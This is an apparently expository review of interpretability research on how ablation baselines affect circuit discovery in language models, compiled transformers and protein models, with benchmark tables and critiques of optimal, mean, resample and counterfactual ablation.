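|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 0.0584 | 0.0405 | 0.0559 | 0.0296 | 0.0035 |
| Optimal loss as a share of this loss (median) | 11.1% | 33.0% | 17.7% | 88.9% | 100% |
| Rank correlation with counterfactual loss | 0.590 | 0.825 | 0.828 | 1 | 0.907 |

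For the median component, misleading information introduced by the ablation, rather than the component's absence, caused about two-thirds of the loss under mean ablation and almost nine-tenths under zero ablation. Optimal ablation would therefore usually give a shorter list of components whose ablation loss exceeds a fixed threshold.

Optimal ablation's ranking of the components was also the closest to counterfactual ablation's, with a correlation of 0.907, even though optimal ablation needs no altered prompts. Li and Janson count this agreement in favour of their method because they consider counterfactual ablation the best earlier method where suitable prompts exist.

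The two methods differ more in the size of the losses than in how they rank components. Their losses are similar for the median component, but the average loss under optimal ablation is only 12% of the average under counterfactual ablation. A few components must therefore have much larger losses under counterfactual ablation. One possible reason is that a head that copies names would then copy one that is not in the original prompt.

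### Uniform gradient sampling

A better way of searching through the edges can also make circuits smaller, even with the same baseline. ACDC, a widely used method still included in the *CircuitKIT* (2026) toolkit, starts with the whole network and considers one edge at a time. It removes the edge if doing so changes the result by less than a set tolerance. Whether an edge stays can depend on which edges ACDC has already removed. ACDC also isn't practical with optimal ablation, because the best constants would have to be found again for every candidate circuit.

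Li and Janson's own search, uniform gradient sampling, considers all the edges together. Each edge has a probability θ of belonging to the circuit. For every prompt, the method draws a coefficient α for each edge, which then carries

α · (normal value) + (1 − α) · (baseline)

An α of 1 keeps the edge and an α of 0 ablates it. With probability θ(1 − θ), the method draws α uniformly between 0 and 1, and it uses only these draws to learn about the edge. They make up 25% of draws when the edge is undecided (θ = 0.5) and 9% when θ = 0.9. The share should be low because partly ablated edges distort the estimates for all the other edges.

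The method works because the average slope of the loss between α = 0 (edge ablated) and α = 1 (edge kept) equals the total change in loss between those two points, which is also why integrated gradients satisfies completeness. The slope at a random α is a noisy estimate of the edge's total effect, but one backward pass gives such estimates for many edges at once.

The search then raises or lowers each θ, with a penalty on the expected number of edges and a smaller penalty on using many different nodes. At the end, it keeps the edges whose θ is above a threshold. An otherwise similar search with Hard Concrete gates did worse at every circuit size.

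For optimal ablation, the constants are learned during the search. The search updates a constant only where an edge is fully ablated, because otherwise the constant would be fitted to a mixture of itself and the normal value. Before comparing circuits, Li and Janson discarded these constants and fitted new ones for each circuit, including the circuits found by ACDC.

Using counterfactual ablation for both uniform gradient sampling and ACDC isolates the gain from the search method, because the baseline is the same. Uniform gradient sampling found an indirect-object circuit with 385 edges and a loss of 0.220. This circuit had 52% fewer edges than the smallest ACDC circuit with a similar loss, and its loss was 48% lower than the best ACDC circuit of similar size.

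### The gain from the baseline

Comparing circuits found by uniform gradient sampling with different kinds of ablation isolates the effect of the baseline. At 1,000 edges, about 3% of the network, the loss on the indirect-object task was 32% lower with optimal ablation than with counterfactual ablation, 62% lower than with mean ablation and 88% lower than with resample ablation. The gaps were larger for smaller circuits. Optimal ablation also had the lowest loss on the Greater-Than task.

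Optimal ablation gave a lower loss at every circuit size, so a circuit could also reach a given loss with fewer edges. Li and Janson give percentage reductions for loss but not for edges. The reduction in edges also depends on how quickly the loss falls as edges are added.

This comparison is fairer than the one between And-Or graphs with fixed and learned baselines, because every circuit has to match the same outputs, which are the network's normal predictions on unaltered prompts.

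Researchers had already found circuits for both tasks by hand. With optimal ablation, the best circuits of the same size had 29% lower loss than the hand-made circuit on the indirect-object task and 42% lower loss on Greater-Than. With the other kinds of ablation, circuits with fewer edges than the hand-made ones had 84–85% lower loss on the indirect-object task and 70–84% lower loss on Greater-Than.

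Li and Janson argue that the hand-made circuits probably contain the important components, because they came from careful study of the network. If so, the other ablation methods make good circuits look bad by inserting misleading information. The same numbers would appear if the hand-made circuits lacked important parts and the fitted constants compensated for their absence.

A gentler baseline doesn't shorten every kind of explanation. Li, Davies and Nadeau (2023), in *Circuit Breaking*, searched GPT-2 small for edges to cut to make its text less toxic. Cutting 12 edges with zero ablation had roughly the same effect as cutting 84 with mean ablation. They also weighted the training objective slightly differently in the two runs, so the baseline may not explain the whole difference. But the direction makes sense, because a more disruptive replacement does more damage per edge, so fewer cuts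 are needed to break a behaviour but more edges must be kept to preserve it.

### Whether the constants do the circuit's work

Optimal ablation fits about 19,000 constants for GPT-2 small: 64 for each attention head, and 768 for each MLP block and for the input. Li and Janson acknowledge that these constants could activate mechanisms that the network doesn't normally use for the task.

Suppose a network gets its answer from component A. A second component, B, also computes the right answer, but the network multiplies B's output by a switch that is always 0. A circuit search using optimal ablation could replace A with 0 and the switch with the constant 1. The resulting circuit would use B and match the network's output perfectly, although the network never uses B. Mean ablation couldn't produce this circuit, because it would set the switch to its mean, which is 0.

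One of Li and Janson's replies is that constants only take computation away from the network, since they carry no information about the prompt and add no new operations. This limits what the constants can do but doesn't rule out the switch, which also carries no information about the prompt.

They also argue that a network is unlikely to have many unused mechanisms for a complex task, because this would waste capacity. The indirect-object task challenges this argument, because earlier researchers found "backup" heads in GPT-2 small that seem to take over when the main heads are ablated. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tried to identify these backup heads by ablating each head separately and ranking the heads by effect. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, this ranking scored only 0.60 with zero ablation, 0.69 with resampling and 0.75 with the mean. A ranking that accounted for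 the ablation of the main heads scored at least 0.94 with every replacement, so a head's effect in the intact network poorly predicts what it can do in an ablated one.

Ahmad and colleagues dispute that such heads are dormant. Seven of the ten heads they could test in this circuit were already working against the main signal in the intact network, and their opposition weakened in proportion to the signal. On this account, ablation doesn't switch on a hidden mechanism. But the heads still contribute differently once other components are ablated, so a circuit that matches the network's output may not show how the intact network produces it.

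Li and Janson's strongest reply is an experiment comparing random circuits with ones found by uniform gradient sampling. If the constants could make almost any set of edges perform the task, the random circuits should do well too. The circuits had 400 to 500 edges for the indirect-object task and 200 to 300 for Greater-Than.

| Loss | Mean | Resample | Counterfactual | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
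| Indirect object, random circuits | 4.529 | 6.527 | 4.264 | 2.723 |
| Indirect object, found circuit | 0.264 | 1.779 | 0.191 | 0.176 |
| Greater-Than, random circuits | 1.010 | 2.109 | 1.785 | 0.900 |
| Greater-Than, found circuit | 0.033 | 0.056 | 0.021 | 0.029 |

The random circuits did far worse than the found ones, so the constants can't perform the task by themselves. But on the indirect-object task, the random circuits' loss was 40% lower with optimal ablation than with mean ablation, and the found circuit's loss was 33% lower. Constants can push the network towards answers that are plausible for every prompt, such as common names, even without a circuit that chooses between the two names in the sentence. Some of the found circuit's improvement may also come from this effect.

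Li and Janson emphasise that the indirect-object circuit they found was 101 standard deviations better than random circuits with optimal ablation, compared with 82 with counterfactual ablation. This is partly because the random circuits' losses varied less with optimal ablation. But the random circuits' loss was about 15 times the found circuit's with optimal ablation, 17 times with mean ablation and 22 times with counterfactual ablation. On Greater-Than, the found circuit's loss was lower with counterfactual ablation than with optimal ablation. However, to save time, they fitted the constants for only 200 batches instead of the usual 10,000, which puts optimal ablation at a disadvantage.

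Random circuits are also easy to outperform. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), which uses resample ablation, each of 75 circuits outperformed all 100 random sets of edges of the same size. A search that chooses edges and constants together might find something like the path through B, but random sampling almost never would.

A stricter test is whether a circuit makes the same mistakes as the network. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) fitted optimal constants to existing circuits, which improved agreement for some circuits that complete documentation in computer code but left large gaps on the indirect-object task. Adding 63 missing combinations of attention head and position to an indirect-object circuit raised its agreement with the network's errors from 14.2% to 75.1%. Better constants therefore couldn't replace the missing parts, and a circuit with low loss over the whole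 vocabulary didn't necessarily make the same errors as the network.

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) uses mean ablation for a related reason. In early experiments, replacing activations with those from other inputs made it easier to get good scores, but the circuits were less complete. The baseline that gives the smallest circuit at a given score may do so by making the test easier.

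### Later benchmark results

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) compared mean, counterfactual and optimal ablation in *MIB*, a benchmark for methods that locate circuits. They combined each with edge attribution patching, a fast method that scores an edge by multiplying the gradient by the difference between its normal and baseline values. They then kept the highest-scoring edges to form circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the network to all of it.

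Every row except the last gives the average gap between the circuit's score and the network's across these sizes, so lower is better. The last row is for a small network trained to contain a known circuit, and gives the probability that an edge in that circuit ranks above one outside it, so higher is better.

| Test | Mean | Counterfactual | Optimal | Random edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, indirect object | 0.29 | 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.75 |
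| Qwen-2.5 0.5B, indirect object | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.72 |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B, multiple choice | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.73 |
| Known circuit | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.44 |

Counterfactual ablation did best on all three tests with ordinary language models, and by a very wide margin on GPT-2 small. But Mueller and colleagues evaluated every circuit with counterfactual ablation, so they expected circuits found the same way to do well. When they instead compared the circuits' edges with those of a known circuit, counterfactual ablation came last, although the differences were small.

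They also tested a simplified version of Li and Janson's method. To save computation, they fitted a constant for each component separately before choosing any edges, instead of learning the constants and the circuit together.

Edge attribution patching can also erase the advantage of an optimal constant. In the example where later layers use only a component's square, the gradient is 2 when the component is +1 and −2 when it is −1. With the optimal constant +1, the scores are (1 − 1) · 2 = 0 and (−1 − 1) · (−2) = 4, for an average of 2. With the mean, both scores are 2, so the average is the same, even though the actual loss is 0 with the optimal constant and 1 with the mean. This may partly explain why mean and optimal ablation had such similar scores on GPT-2 small.

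Mueller and colleagues also tested uniform gradient sampling with counterfactual ablation. It scored 0.03 on the indirect-object task with both GPT-2 small and Qwen, but a worse 0.20 on multiple choice. A version of edge attribution patching that averages gradients along a path, as integrated gradients does, scored 0.03, 0.02 and 0.08 on the same three tests. Uniform gradient sampling had clearly beaten ACDC, but here it was no better than this method, which needs less computation. It also needed too much memory for the larger models, and computing optimal constants for them took too long.

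Small circuits may be the most sensitive to the baseline, because more of the network's activity comes from the baseline when a circuit keeps fewer edges. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) reports circuits for completing code documentation that worked with counterfactual ablation but had zero accuracy with mean ablation, including one with 64 edges in Gemma-3-1B and one with 512 in Llama-3.2-3B. However, a 512-edge circuit in Llama-3.2-1B still scored 0.92. Circuits that also worked with other kinds of ablation generally kept most of the network's edges.

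## Compiled transformers and protein models: does the baseline change the circuit or only its size?

When a circuit works with one baseline and fails with another, the circuit may be wrong, or the two baselines may be testing different things. It is hard to tell which in a trained network, because nobody knows the right circuit. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, avoided this problem by using Tracr, a tool that compiles a short program into a transformer's weights without training. Researchers can then work out the right circuit from the program, but they found that the right circuit still depended on the baseline.

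### One program, two correct circuits

One of the compiled networks, X-Proportion, reads a sequence of letters and outputs, at each position, the proportion of letters so far that are x. For the sequence y, x, z, x, w, the outputs are 0, 0.5, 0.333, 0.5 and 0.4. An MLP block marks which letters are x, and an attention head in the next layer averages these marks over all the letters up to the current one. The head selects those letters by their positions, which it gets through an edge directly from the input. The network uses only the positions from this edge.

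With zero ablation, the edge has to be in the circuit. Replacing its value with zero removes the positions, so the head can't distinguish earlier letters from later ones. If the head then averaged over the whole sequence, it would output 0.4 everywhere, which is right only at the last position.

With resample ablation, the circuit can leave out the edge. Suppose the edge's value comes from another sequence, z, w, w, y, x. The third letter is now w instead of z, but the head still receives the same positions, so its output doesn't change.

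Mean ablation preserves the positions if it uses a separate mean for each one, but not if it uses a single mean over all of them. Li and Janson's optimal constants would also lose the positions, because each constant is the same at every position. Optimal ablation would therefore need an edge on this network that resample ablation doesn't, even though a constant chosen separately for each position could never do worse than resampling.

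An earlier study had treated the zero-ablation circuit as the correct one and used it to grade three search methods, including ACDC. All three used resample ablation or an approximation of it, and none fully recovered that circuit. Miller and colleagues adapted two of the methods to work on edges instead of nodes, then graded all three against the resample-ablation circuit, which they all recovered perfectly. The methods had scored lower in the earlier study because they left out an edge that is unnecessary under resample ablation.

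Miller and colleagues conclude that the choice of ablation partly determines the task. In indirect object identification, for example, mean ablation tests only how the network selects between the names, taking as given that a name should come next. Zero ablation also tests the mechanism that predicts a name.

The network runs the same program whichever baseline we use, but the baseline affects which parts of that program the explanation leaves out. The resample circuit for X-Proportion is smaller because every input has the same positions, and someone who saw only that circuit wouldn't learn that the network uses positions.

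### How the scores of published circuits moved

Miller and colleagues also tested three circuits that other researchers had found in trained language models. For the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small, the score is the circuit's logit for the right name minus its logit for the wrong one, as a percentage of the same difference in the full network. A score above 100% means the difference is larger in the circuit than in the full network, and a negative score means the circuit gives the wrong name the higher logit.

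The researchers who discovered the circuit reported a score of 87%. They replaced the outputs of whole nodes with means and specified the word positions at which each node belonged to the circuit. Some other reasonable choices raised the score, and others lowered it.

| Change to the test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of whole nodes | Much higher |
| Use activations from other prompts instead of means | Lower |
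| Ablate at every word position instead of specified ones | Lower |
| Compute the means from more prompts | Higher |
| Compute a percentage for each prompt, then average | Much higher |

The most worrying result is the median score for edges at specified positions, which was well above 100%. The original researchers described their circuit in terms of edges and positions, so this version tests their hypothesis most directly.

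The last change in the table is to the order of averaging and computing percentages, and doesn't involve the network. Suppose the full network scores the right name above the wrong one by 4 on one prompt and by 1 on another, and the circuit does so by 3 and by 2. Averaging these differences first gives 2.5 for both the network and the circuit, or 100%. Computing the percentages first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%.

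Scores varied widely between single prompts. The middle half spanned up to about 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. Scores can get that high when the network's own outputs for the two names are nearly equal, because the calculation then divides by a number close to zero.

These shifts affect the size of circuits as well as their scores, because a researcher has more reason to look for further edges when a circuit scores 60% than when it scores 100%. Miller and colleagues suggest that the original researchers might have included different edges if they had used a different test.

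The second circuit recalls whether a famous athlete plays football, baseball or basketball, using the model Pythia-2.8B. When Miller and colleagues ablated the whole network with mean activations, it was right about 33% of the time, as expected from guessing. When they used activations from another prompt instead, accuracy fell to 0%, because the other prompt always named an athlete from a different sport. Li and Janson distinguish this kind of misleading information from a mere loss of information. The published circuit also scored 0% with this baseline. This doesn't refute its discoverers, who only aimed to locate where the model recalls the fact, but it would refute a claim that the circuit was complete.

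The third circuit fills in argument names in the documentation of Python functions. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges, it too performed much better with mean activations than with activations from other prompts.

### Repeated segments in proteins

*Induction Meets Biology* (Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues, 2026) compares the circuits that different counterfactual inputs produce for the same task. It studies two transformers, ESM-3 (1.4 billion parameters) and ESM-C (600 million). Both were trained on proteins, which are chains of amino acids written as strings of letters, and learned to predict hidden letters.

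Many proteins contain the same segment twice, although mutations often make the two copies slightly different. In the task, one letter is missing from one copy, and the model can predict it from the other. The table gives the accuracy of both models, and the share of ESM-3's attention heads and MLP blocks that a circuit needed for 85% faithfulness.

| Sequences | ESM-3 accuracy | ESM-C accuracy | ESM-3 circuit |
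|---|---|---|---|
| Random letters, identical copies | 99.8% | 99.9% | About 14% |
| Natural proteins, identical copies | 99.0% | 99.4% | About 14% |
| Natural proteins, differing copies | 79.0% | 79.7% | About 17% |

ESM-C needed about 25% of its components for all three kinds of sequence. The researchers built the circuits only from sequences that the models handled well. To find a circuit, they scored each component with attribution patching, averaging the gradient along a path between the normal and counterfactual inputs. They then added components in order from the highest score down until the circuit reached 85%.

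When the copies differed, the average ESM-3 circuit had 158 attention heads and 46 MLP blocks. Most heads attend to the position a fixed number of letters ahead or behind. A few, called induction heads, find the matching position in the other copy and reproduce its letter. Other components respond to particular amino acids or to groups with similar chemistry.

### Four ways to corrupt the second copy

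Each counterfactual input leaves unchanged the copy that has the missing letter and corrupts the other copy. In one of the paper's examples, the first copy is RLRHQLSFYG_PFALG, with the gap at the eleventh letter. The table shows what happens to the second copy.

| Counterfactual | Second copy | Letter that lines up with the gap |
|---|---|---|
| None (original) | KLRHQLSFYGVAFALG | V, the right answer |
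| Similar amino acids | RIKYEIAYFAISYSIA | I |
| Dissimilar amino acids, half the letters | KLRHQDWPDGRWPALI | R |
| Shuffled | QLFHYGARFLKLSAVG | K |
| Masked | Blank throughout | Blank |

The similar and dissimilar letters come from BLOSUM62, a table that scores how readily one amino acid replaces another in evolution. The mask token is a better baseline here than in the language models discussed earlier, because ESM-3 was trained to treat it as a blank.

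Pomerants and colleagues first confirmed that each corruption lowered the model's accuracy far more than the same corruption applied to an unrelated segment at the same distance. Corrupting only a fifth of the letters had a weaker effect, so they didn't use it to look for circuits.

Using similar amino acids as counterfactuals gave the smallest circuits at every level of faithfulness. For identical copies, circuits found with dissimilar amino acids had about the same number of components at 85% faithfulness, but for differing copies, similar amino acids gave clearly smaller circuits. These circuits were largely contained in those found with the other counterfactuals.

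Pomerants and colleagues then tested each circuit with the counterfactuals that they hadn't used to find it. Faithfulness stayed comparable, even when they tested small circuits with counterfactuals that normally produced larger ones. They conclude that the choice of counterfactual affects a circuit's compactness more than it affects the underlying mechanism, and that using similar amino acids gives a better ranking of the components that matter.

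Masking could add components to the circuit that don't help find the missing letter. Some components may respond differently to a blank than to any letter, so their activations would change a lot when the second copy becomes blank, which could give them high scores. A baseline that represents absence well could therefore still produce a longer explanation than one that doesn't.

### Do the two studies conflict?

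Testing a circuit with a baseline that wasn't used to find it helps explain why the two studies reached different conclusions. In the protein models, the smaller circuits passed this test, so the extra components in the larger circuits were mostly unnecessary. In X-Proportion, the smaller circuit would fail because it leaves out the edge that carries the positions, and zero ablation would then remove them.

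The difference lies in what each baseline removes. All four protein counterfactuals remove roughly the same information, because each disrupts the match between the two copies and leaves everything else in place, including the positions, the rest of the protein and the copy with the gap. In X-Proportion, zero ablation and resample ablation remove different information, so they can require different circuits even with a perfect search.

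A different counterfactual could probably change the protein circuit in the same way. Suppose only the letter that lines up with the gap changed, from V to I. The two copies would still match nearly everywhere else, so components that only detect the match would have almost the same activations on both inputs. A circuit could then keep just the components that copy the letter.

In another experiment that supports this, Pomerants and colleagues gradually replaced the second copy's letters with similar ones but kept the letter that lined up with the gap. For segments of 20 letters, the induction heads' contribution held up until about 70% of the letters had changed, then fell sharply. The model can therefore match two copies that differ a great deal, so a counterfactual has to change most of a long segment to test how the model finds the match.

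The overlap between the protein circuits is weaker evidence for a shared mechanism than it seems. The circuits for differing copies contain nearly all of ESM-3's MLP blocks, so any two of them will have many components in common. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* found that in language models, even circuits for different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56, where 1 means identical. The tests with swapped counterfactuals are more convincing because they measure what the circuits do.

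Those tests also avoid a problem with comparing circuit sizes at 85% faithfulness, where a more damaging counterfactual sets an easier target. Pomerants and colleagues use a relative score like the one described earlier, so its scale depends on the output of the fully ablated model. Suppose the full model gives the right amino acid an average log probability of −0.1. If ablating everything with one counterfactual lowers this to −5.1, a circuit reaches 85% at −0.85, a probability of about 43%. If another counterfactual lowers it only to −2.1, the circuit has to reach −0.4, or about 67%. Circuits tested with the same counterfactual all have the same target.

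Pomerants and colleagues also checked individual neurons, because they had used BLOSUM62 both to build the counterfactual and to identify neurons that respond to similar amino acids. When they searched again with shuffled copies, they recovered 83.29% of the neurons they had found before, and 73.5% of those with a biological interpretation. Most of the biological findings therefore don't depend on the counterfactual, but the lower figure suggests that the counterfactual partly influenced which neurons they found.

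### Changing the baseline for an existing circuit

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* finds circuits for six tasks in five language models, then measures how much accuracy falls when each circuit's components are set to zero. It repeats its main experiments with a second baseline, setting each component to its mean over altered prompts for the same task.

They report two measures. Necessity is how much more accuracy falls when the circuit is ablated than when a random set of the same size is ablated, as a fraction of normal accuracy. The specificity gap is how many more percentage points accuracy on a task falls when its own circuit is ablated than when another task's circuit is ablated.

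| | Zero ablation | Mean ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity, heads and MLP blocks | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| Necessity, neurons | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Specificity gap, heads and MLP blocks | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Specificity gap, neurons | 29.4 | 36.1 |

Under both baselines, circuits made of whole components matter for a task but aren't specific to it, while circuits made of neurons are much more specific. Accuracy losses under the two baselines correlated at 0.97 for components and 0.86 for neurons.

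This result is narrower than the one for proteins. The researchers changed only the values used to ablate circuits they had already found, so the experiment can't show whether searching with zero would give circuits of the same size as searching with means. The component circuits may also be too large for the baseline to matter much. For the smallest Gemma model, a typical circuit for one prompt contained 20 to 24 of the 26 MLP blocks, and removing that many would probably break the model whatever values replaced their outputs.

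*Conditional Co-Ablation* tested four baselines in its search for GPT-2 small's backup heads: zeros, means, resampled activations and random values from a matching normal distribution. Its method measures how much more a head matters once the three main heads are removed. The method's score varied by 0.03 across the baselines, compared with 0.15 for the ranking that ablates each head alone.

Subtraction probably makes the method more stable, because any damage a replacement value does equally before and after the main heads are removed cancels out. The choice of heads to remove first had a much larger effect than the choice of replacement. Instead removing sets of three other heads that did similar damage lowered the average score from about 0.94 to 0.40.

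### Mean ablation in weight-sparse transformers

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* describes a trained network in which a counterfactual baseline hides part of the mechanism, much as resampling does in X-Proportion. Researchers at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most weights to zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. They looked for the smallest circuit that reached a fixed loss on each of 20 simple tasks.

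With mean ablation, these circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of ordinary transformers that predicted code equally well. The circuit for closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark has only 12 nodes and 9 edges. The nodes are much smaller units than attention heads, so these counts aren't comparable with those for GPT-2 small.

In one task, a program creates a variable as either a set or a string, and the model must later choose the operation that fits the variable's type. The model first copies the variable's name to the place where the program sets its value. When the name appears again, the model uses it to look up the type.

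The two prompts in each pair use the same variable name and differ only in the type. If one prompt provides the baselines for the other, the activations that carry the name hardly change, so the circuit can leave out the part that copies the name. The researchers therefore replaced activations with their means over the training data, where variable names vary. Means over the task's own prompts might not have been enough, because in one version of the task the name is always "current", and a separate mean for each position could preserve it just as a counterfactual prompt does.

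Mean ablation also needed a correction, because the pruned models' output probabilities were often badly calibrated. The researchers fitted a scale and a shift to the final logits before measuring the loss, and they say it is unclear whether this is justified in general. Like Li and Janson's constants, these fitted numbers can repair some of the damage from ablation, but there are far fewer of them.

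The researchers acknowledge that mean ablation is an imperfect test. A stricter test, causal scrubbing, has two requirements. First, if two values of a node have the same meaning under the explanation, swapping them shouldn't affect performance. Second, if a node is irrelevant under the explanation, replacing its value with any value it takes on the training data shouldn't affect performance. The circuits met the first requirement for only some tasks. In early experiments, the second requirement alone was much harder to satisfy than the mean ablation test.

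They give several reasons for accepting the weaker test. An unnatural mean for a node can affect a circuit only if the circuit depends on that node, and it should then hurt performance more often than it helps, making the circuit look worse. They also found that ablating only the circuits' own nodes severely damaged the network's performance. This shows that the chosen nodes matter, but not that the circuits include every node that does.

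Random replacements disrupt a circuit more than mean replacements do because their effects add up. Suppose a circuit leaves out 1,000 nodes, and each one independently moves the output up or down by about 0.01 from prompt to prompt. Replacing each node with its mean removes this variation. If the nodes are instead replaced with randomly drawn values, the variation remains but is unrelated to the prompt, and together it moves the output by about 0.3. To pass with random replacements, a circuit would have to tolerate that noise or include more of the nodes that cause it.
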